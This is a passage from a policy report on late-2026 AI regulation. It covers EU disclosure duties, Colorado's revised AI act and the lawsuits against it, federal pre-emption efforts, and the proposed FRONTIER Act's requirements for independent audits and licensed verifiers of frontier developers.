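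Some legal duties to disclose continue after a developer leaves the EU market. The Act generally requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore still read about a departed company's old models, but not about new ones that the company never offered in Europe. The Commission has little authority over a model that a developer trains in the United States and uses only in its own laboratories, though California's rules on internal use may cover it.

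A company can also stay and challenge the law in court. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based on giving notice, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but it left Colorado's developers with a weaker law.

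Industry doesn't always succeed. The same trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

The Colorado case also shows that a developer's own government may help it avoid legal duties. If the US government left an international disclosure regime and wanted its companies free of similar duties at home, it could try to override state law. It would have much less power over EU rules, although it could threaten tariffs in a dispute over them.

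### Federal pre-emption and the audit bill

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute pre-empting, or displacing, state laws on frontier AI. The Trump administration had instead issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

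*White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. An executive order or agency statement can lead to lawsuits and make state officials nervous, but California's frontier law remains in force unless Congress or a court sets it aside.

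The leading bill in Congress would add federal duties while restricting the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft in June 2026 (summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. A developer that refused could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

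For one continuing violation, that comes to $365 million a year. This would be ruinous for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the draft's duties began. For a developer with $50 billion, it would be about 0.7% of revenue, which the company might pay if it badly wanted to keep a training run secret. The draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a developer could have waited for them to end.

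The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to write risk-management plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach. The risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason not to compete for customers by being lenient, but only if the government can detect leniency.

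Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says that outside testers in general can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless something obliges it to fix them (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI backs the bill, so at least one large developer is willing to accept a legal duty that it can't withdraw from at will.

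As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That would have made the whole country depend on one law. If Congress later repealed that law, or a regulator stopped enforcing it, developers would have faced no state audit rule until the states could act again.

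Trahan published an outline on 19 November that changes this to "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Disclosure would then depend less on Congress, since Illinois could keep stricter audits even if Congress weakened the federal rules. Developers would still face several sets of rules, which the industry wants pre-emption to end. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

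The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has opposed federal AI legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With full attendance, that is up to 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate beyond the Democrats' seats.

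At a panel on 1 December, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and EPIC's director did not expect one. Schruers expected some federal progress but doubted it would be very comprehensive.
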